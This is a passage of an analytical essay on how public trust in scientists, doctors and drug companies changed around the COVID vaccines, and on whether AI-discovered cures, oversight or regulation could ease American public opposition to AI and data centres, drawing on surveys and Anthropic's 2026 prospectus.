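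Before the COVID-19 vaccines arrived, the speed of their development worried people. In September 2020, while Trump was talking about having a vaccine before the election, Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans said they would take one, down from 72% in May. About three-quarters thought regulators would probably approve a vaccine before they fully understood whether it was safe and effective. A company that promises to fit a century of medical progress into a decade should expect the same worry.

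The table shows how trust changed. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports Pew's figures on confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* covers the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the government's main public health agency. The industry ratings are Gallup's, with the 2025 figures as reported by EMARKETER.

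| Opinion | Before the vaccines | After | Latest in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in scientists (Kennedy and Kikuchi) | 87% (April 2020) | 77% (December 2021) | 77% (October 2025) |
| The same, Republicans only | 85% (April 2020) | 63% (December 2021) | 65% (October 2025) |
| High confidence in the CDC | 82% (February 2020) | 56% (June 2022) | 60% (October 2024) |
| Positive view of the healthcare industry (Gallup) | 51% (August 2020) | 36% (August 2021) | 36% (August 2025) |
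| Positive view of the drug industry (Gallup) | 27% (August 2019) | 18% (August 2023) | 28% (August 2025) |

None of these groups had clearly gained trust a year or more after the vaccines arrived. The healthcare industry was most popular in August 2020, when people were still waiting for a vaccine. Within a year it had lost its whole gain from 38% in 2019, although most American adults had received at least one dose by then.

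According to Gallup's *Retail, Pharmaceutical Industries Slip in Public Esteem*, Republicans' positive ratings of the drug industry averaged 37% before the pandemic. They rose to 45% in August 2020, when drug companies were working with a Republican president but had not yet delivered anything. By 2023 they had fallen to 13%, even though the industry had produced the vaccine that a Republican administration had paid for. Democrats' positive ratings averaged 31% before the pandemic and were only slightly lower in 2023.

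The split appeared in other surveys too. AP-NORC's *Major declines in the public's confidence in science* (2023) reports that 40% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in medicine in 2018. By 2022 the Republican figure had dropped to 26%, while the Democratic figure had hardly changed. Republicans' confidence in the scientific community halved. The survey had switched from mostly face-to-face interviews to a mix that included online questionnaires, which may account for some of the overall change, but it is hard to see why that would affect only one party.

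Some of this decline came before the vaccines, so they can't explain all of it. High confidence in the CDC had already dropped from 82% to 68% by May 2020, more than half of its eventual fall. Pew found that Republicans' confidence in scientists had slipped to 77% by November 2020, before anyone outside a trial had received a dose. AP-NORC's *Amidst the Pandemic, Confidence in the Scientific Community Becomes Increasingly Polarized* (2022) shows that the partisan gap on medicine had already widened in a survey conducted between December 2020 and early May 2021. People were arguing about masks, closed schools and lockdowns well before they argued about vaccination.

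But the vaccines in some ways prolonged the argument. Republicans' confidence in scientists fell by another 14 points in the year after the vaccines arrived, as governments and employers began to require vaccination. Officials also promised more than the vaccines could do. In July 2021 President Biden said, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." The vaccines were very good at preventing death, but many vaccinated people caught the virus that winter.

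Doctors lost trust as well. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected more than 580,000 survey responses in 24 rounds. The share of adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and it fell in every demographic group studied. The early question was about handling the outbreak and the later one was about doing "what is right", so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But people who answered both versions in 2023 gave similar answers, which suggests that most of the decline is real.

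Perlis and colleagues also found that unvaccinated people with high trust in doctors and hospitals were more likely to have been vaccinated by the next round of the survey. Trust therefore seems to have done more to increase vaccination than the vaccine did to increase trust. This is awkward for AI companies, which hope that the medicine will come first and that trust will follow.

There is one sign that success helped. The share of Americans who considered childhood vaccines "very safe" rose from 54% in 2019 to 70% in 2022, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *One Year In* (2026). It has since fallen to 57%. The pandemic may have convinced some people that vaccines work without improving their opinion of those who make or recommend them. Trust might also have fallen further without a vaccine.

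More recent changes in trust have little to do with any cure. In the same Harvard poll, trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell from 77% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later, after the second Trump administration had replaced the agency's leaders. Trust in an institution can apparently depend more on who runs it than on what it has achieved. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that trust in the CDC held steady over the six months to July.

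### Who gets the credit

Scientists discover a cure, a company makes it, a government may pay for it, and a doctor gives it to the patient. People can be grateful for the cure and credit only one of them, or none.

Salk and the March of Dimes got most of the credit for the polio vaccine, and few people remember the companies that made the doses. When a television interviewer asked Salk who owned the patent, he answered that the people did, and asked, "Could you patent the sun?" Millions of families had given money to the campaign, so they could feel that the vaccine was partly theirs.

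Credit for the Covid vaccines was much harder to keep. Trump had a strong claim to it, but some of his own supporters booed when he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021. If a president can't get credit from devoted supporters, a technology company with few admirers should not count on getting it.

People seem readiest to trust whoever treats them in person. Rozansky (2026) reports in *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* that people's confidence in their own providers has remained high, while confidence in American health institutions has fallen since Trump's second term began. If Claude helps a drug company find a medicine, a patient who takes it will probably thank her doctor first and may not know that AI was involved.

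An AI company could claim more credit by developing and selling the drug under its own name, but it would then have to answer for the price. The hepatitis C cure is a discouraging precedent. In 2013 the drug company Gilead released a pill that, combined with other drugs, could clear the virus from most patients within about three months. It charged $84,000 for a course. Many insurers and state programmes restricted the drug to the sickest patients, and the Senate investigated the price.

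Six years later, the drug industry ranked last of 25 industries in a Gallup poll, and 58% of Americans viewed it negatively. Gallup pointed to high prices, lobbying and the industry's role in the opioid crisis. High prices could also damage public opinion of gene therapy. The first one for inherited blindness cost $850,000 for both eyes, and several later gene therapies cost more than $2 million.

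Money is a large part of why people distrust medicine. Perlis and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons given by 200 people with little or no trust in doctors and hospitals. The most common reason, at 35%, was that doctors and hospitals put money ahead of patients. KFF's *Public Views on Prescription Drug Costs* (2026) found that 59% of Americans worry about affording prescription drugs and 72% want more regulation of drug prices. In *America Speaks!* (2026), a poll for the research advocacy group Research!America, a quarter of adults named the cost of care as the country's most important health issue, well ahead of cancer.

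A low price doesn't guarantee gratitude, however. The Covid vaccines were free to recipients, and trust still fell. Drug companies made enormous profits from them at taxpayers' expense, which gave people who suspected the companies' motives evidence to cite. It's reasonable to guess from these cases that high prices reduce trust in a company, but no study seems to have tested this directly by offering people the same cure at different prices and asking what they thought of its maker.

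A cure for cancer might still win more gratitude than a vaccine did. People who take a vaccine are healthy and can't tell whether it saved them, but they notice a sore arm or a fever. Someone whose tumour disappears knows what the drug has done for her, and so does her family. Nobody is likely to lose a job for refusing a cancer drug, either. But a cure for one cancer helps only people with that cancer, and everyone else will mostly hear about its price.

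## Whether visible AGI will bring a backlash, and whether cures would soften it

Any cure that AI produces will arrive while AI is also changing people's jobs, their electricity bills and how much power a few companies hold. Some in the industry fear that these changes will turn the public against AI before any cure can win people over. Many people still think of AI as a chatbot that makes mistakes. They argue that when the public sees AI doing most skilled work, people will realise how much they could lose, and will vote and protest until governments restrict it. Those restrictions would delay new medicines too.

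Developers' forecasts make a backlash fairly plausible. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubts that workers will adapt as well as farmers did when machines took over their work. Farmers could move to factories, he argues, but AI covers so many mental skills that someone who loses a job in finance may find jobs in consulting and law disappearing too. He worries that people with lower intellectual ability could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

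### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also warns of a backlash in its October 2026 prospectus, but mostly one caused by something going wrong rather than by AI working well. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports the company's warning that a serious accident with any frontier AI, even a rival's, could trigger "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses". People turned against nuclear power for this kind of reason after Three Mile Island.

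The prospectus also says that data centres have caused "public controversy" over land, water and electricity, and that new rules or charges could hurt the business. A third passage, quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, is closer to the fear about AGI. It warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "could erode trust", which could happen without any accident.

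The prospectus also uses the phrase "political backlash", but for retaliation by officials who dislike the company's positions on safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, explains that the company fears these officials might investigate it, or treat it worse in government contracts and visa decisions. The risk comes from annoying politicians by asking for more caution, so it is not evidence that the public is turning against AI.

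Companies have to tell investors what could go wrong, and doing so protects them in court, so listing a risk doesn't mean they expect it to happen. But Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* notes that SpaceX's prospectus mentioned a possible "user or advertiser backlash" over its chatbot's behaviour, but apparently not opposition to AI itself. Either Anthropic takes public opposition more seriously than SpaceX does, or its lawyers are more careful.

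Investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic shares in November despite the warnings in its prospectus, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

### Critics who think people should resist

Some critics think opposition to AI is a reasonable response to companies that impose risks on people without asking them, though the word "backlash" makes it sound like an overreaction. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. Direct Message News similarly argues that investors can buy the upside but "nobody can buy out of the downside". Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, reports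 on a petition against the share sale by critics who accuse the company of retreating on its promises about regulation.

These critics have a good case. A town that turns down a data centre after a public hearing is using its legal power, and the benefits to people elsewhere don't oblige it to say yes. Amodei partly agrees. He ranks AI companies among the dangers of powerful AI, points out that they lack the legitimacy of a state, and wants the public to watch them carefully.

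This defence applies only to lawful resistance. Gizmodo mentions reports of several incidents involving gunshots, and at least one Molotov cocktail, in protests against AI and data centres.

Lawful resistance can also harm people who had no part in the decision. The Philippine court that revoked the permit for Golden Rice acted within its powers, but children who lack vitamin A could not take part in the case. Likewise, patients with a rare disease are too few to win a vote on their own.

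How much a restriction would delay cures depends on what it restricts. A ban on superhuman general-purpose AI need not stop a laboratory from using AlphaFold, and it might delay cures only a little if Ricks is right that the future of drug discovery lies in narrow models. The delay could be long if Amodei is right that medicine needs a "virtual biologist" of great general intelligence.

### Signs so far

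Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited.

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | ChatGPT did not exist yet |
| December 2022 | 38% | OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | Millions had tried ChatGPT, and AI executives had warned of extinction |
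| August 2024 | 51% | Chatbots had continued to improve |
| June 2025 | 50% | Amodei had warned about entry-level jobs two weeks earlier |

Concern about AI jumped once and then held steady, although AI became far more capable between 2023 and 2025. In Gallup's surveys, about the same share of people thought AI does more harm than good in 2026 as in 2023. So far, better AI has not made general opinion steadily worse, and people haven't stopped using it.

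Opposition to data centres has grown much faster. Seven in ten Americans oppose one in their area, and in the Annenberg surveys opposition rose by 12 points between the spring and summer of 2026. Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects between late March and June 2025. Most of that sum was for projects that were delayed, not blocked, and a developer turned away by one county may build in the next.

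杨, in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* ("Anthropic's prospectus may list Americans' resistance to AI as a risk factor"), describes both parties as responding to voters' discontent. Representative Byron Donalds, who had proposed limits on data centres in Florida, won the state's Republican primary for governor in August 2026. He had other advantages, so his victory doesn't show that data centres decided the primary. On the day of the primary, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order setting strict standards for data centres.

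Some proposals in Congress would restrict AI companies, and others would make them share their profits. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep the most advanced systems off the market unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, while Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres. Although Sanders's proposal is part of the backlash, the fund would give voters a financial reason to want these companies to do well.

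The industry's election spending suggests that its strategists don't always expect AI to win votes. Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. Its ads attacked him for his past work at Palantir, a data company with immigration-enforcement contracts, rather than for the safety law.

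That is weak evidence of public hostility, though. The cryptocurrency industry's advertisements in the 2024 elections rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, because most voters cared more about other things. Leading the Future has also promoted AI's economic benefits to voters, so it doesn't avoid the subject everywhere. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour regulating AI. According to Stanciuc, the prospectus says the company expects to keep supporting political groups.

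### Half the public already expects it

People who fear a backlash assume that AGI will surprise the public. The best evidence on this comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI and so has an interest in the results. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the key terms. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% expected expert-level AI within two years (by autumn 2027), and the same share expected superhuman AI within five years.

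If half the public already expects expert-level AI, its arrival should be less of a shock, but people who expect it in general can still be outraged when it affects them. Many respondents may have been thinking about the question for the first time, and it is easy to tick "within two years" without imagining what your own job will be like by then.

The survey also found little support for the way companies are building AI, with only 5% wanting expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible. For expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% wanted a halt until it was proven safe and controllable. These figures probably overstate how much people want a halt, because few would object to waiting for proof of safety when they aren't told the downsides of waiting. When Anthropic's survey had people choose between slowing down and other ways of making AI beneficial,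 27% chose slowing down.

People may want more rules as they learn more about AI. The Future of Life Institute found that respondents who knew more about AI saw both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the experiment on regulation described earlier, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and also found more support for regulation among the better informed. If learning about AI changed these people's views, more visible AI could increase demand for rules without making people hate the technology.

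### Are the executives' warnings to blame?

Some critics say Amodei has stoked opposition to AI by talking about lost jobs and concentrated power, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). In a reply quoted by Fortune (2026), he denied that negative opinion was "primarily caused by me or any other AI leader warning about AI's risks" and blamed an older public distrust of institutions.

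In the table of Pew surveys, almost the whole rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. Executives warned of extinction in those months, but people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time, so the timing can't show how much each contributed. Amodei's warning about jobs came two years later, too late to have caused that rise, and Gallup's figures show no clear worsening in the year after it.

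Newer warnings also came too late to explain the opposition to data centres. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) says fears of extinction "broke containment" in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Gallup and Annenberg had measured strong local opposition months earlier.

The warnings may still matter. They could have stopped concern from falling as people got used to chatbots, and alarming texts do lower support for AI in experiments. But when Engagious told focus groups about warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, the conservatives were unmoved. The public distrusts AI executives, so it probably discounts their warnings as well as their promises.

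Distrust explains the level of concern better than it explains the jump. Americans distrusted large companies and the government long before ChatGPT, and their distrust didn't deepen by 14 points in eight months. It may have made them quicker to think the worst of a new technology from large companies.

Direct costs best explain the fight over data centres, because local opposition rose in 2026 while people's expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. The independent monitor of PJM, a power grid that serves about 67 million people in the eastern United States, attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of one auction for generating capacity to existing and expected data centres. That is about $140 per person for a year, though businesses pay part of it. The role of jobs is harder to assess, because most Americans worry about them but far fewer have lost one to AI.

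People can worry about AI without a data centre nearby or a famous AI executive in their own country. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50% of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as Americans, although Italy has far fewer data centres and no company like OpenAI. In South Korea, which has a large technology industry and access to the same warnings, the figure was 16%. But Italy and South Korea also differ in economic growth, politics and much else, so these comparisons don't show how much of American concern comes from power bills and how much from distrust.

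### What a cure could change

One strength of the case for cures is that almost everyone wants them, whatever their party. A tax credit or a cheaper phone would probably have less appeal. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, solving major social and scientific challenges was among the top reasons people gave for developing advanced AI.

A cure might also give AI a group of defenders. In the late 1980s AIDS activists pressed American regulators to speed up access to experimental drugs, and succeeded without most of the public being involved. If AI cured a common cancer, patients and their families could put similar pressure on a politician who wanted to shut down the company behind it. A few organised groups could matter more than average opinion, as with Golden Rice, but this time they might side with the developers. A cure could therefore weaken a backlash even if it hardly changed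 average trust.

Even on Amodei's own schedule, the job losses will probably come before the cures. His forecast of entry-level job losses extends to 2030, and his latest deadline for curing the major diseases is 2036. If both forecasts come true at the last moment, people will live with the job losses for six years before the cures arrive. During that time, companies could offer only treatments for a few diseases and more promises.

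More people may notice AI's effect on their electricity bills than benefit from a cancer cure. Doctors diagnose cancer in about two million Americans a year, or roughly 0.6% of the population. Many more have a relative with cancer, but nearly every household gets an electricity bill every month. More than 150 million Americans also get their health insurance through an employer, so those who lose their jobs to AI may be unable to pay for the drugs it discovers.

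A spectacular cure might also make people more afraid and set off the backlash that companies hope it will prevent. An AI system that cured a disease generations of scientists couldn't would be very convincing evidence of AGI, perhaps more convincing than any chatbot. Many people would be delighted, and some would then wonder what the same system could do to their profession, or what a terrorist could do with its knowledge of biology.

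A cure also doesn't settle who makes the decisions, a problem Altman described in his mocking letter to "dear peasants". Americans fought bitterly over who could require the Covid vaccines, even though the vaccines worked.

### Oversight as another route to trust

When Anthropic asked what would make AI beneficial, people mostly wanted controls on the companies, such as legal liability. The Future of Life Institute found that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many wanted rules like those for medicines, with extensive testing before release. This is awkward for executives who complain about clinical trials, because the public wants similar testing for AI.

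People care more about whether the rules put safety first than about who writes them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, participants who compared pairs of imaginary regulations chose those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Whether governments or companies were the regulators made only about a quarter as much difference, as did whether the rules were national or international. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred companies. Better-off, highly educated people in senior jobs cared less about safety, so a company that listens mainly to them may underestimate how much everyone else cares about it.

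The same study found no clear link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. Support was among the highest in China, which also had the highest trust in AI in Edelman's survey. Support for regulation therefore doesn't come only from distrust, and people might want just as much regulation even if cures made them trust AI companies more.

Liability would be popular, but it might not fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe. According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus says the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. A court can order a company to pay for a disaster, but victims won't get much if the damage is many times what the company and its insurers own. For risks that large, people would need rules that prevent the accident.

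Semafor reports that Amodei has proposed a regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. FINRA can hire experts more easily than a government department can, which matters in a fast-moving industry. But stockbrokers' fees fund it, so sceptics of AI companies might see a similar body as the industry regulating itself. David Sacks attacked the idea for the opposite reason, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Fortune replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

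People seem to want oversight of AI, but it is less certain that oversight raises their trust. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if there were safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks. But KPMG sells such checks, and people are poor at predicting their own feelings.

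Some earlier cases support this, such as the appraisal system in Mayer and Davis's study and the residents' board that helped settle the dispute over genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. But in Monsanto's focus groups, approval by food safety agencies that people distrusted made a seed less popular. Oversight can only build trust in a company if people trust the overseer. Americans trust independent experts more than twice as much as the federal government to make decisions about AI, so who sits on the board could matter a great deal.

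Regulators test drugs more strictly than almost anything else people buy. Most Americans still don't have a positive view of the drug industry, but they take its drugs. Good oversight of AI might have a similar result, with people using AI and letting companies build it without thinking well of those companies. That could be enough to prevent a backlash.
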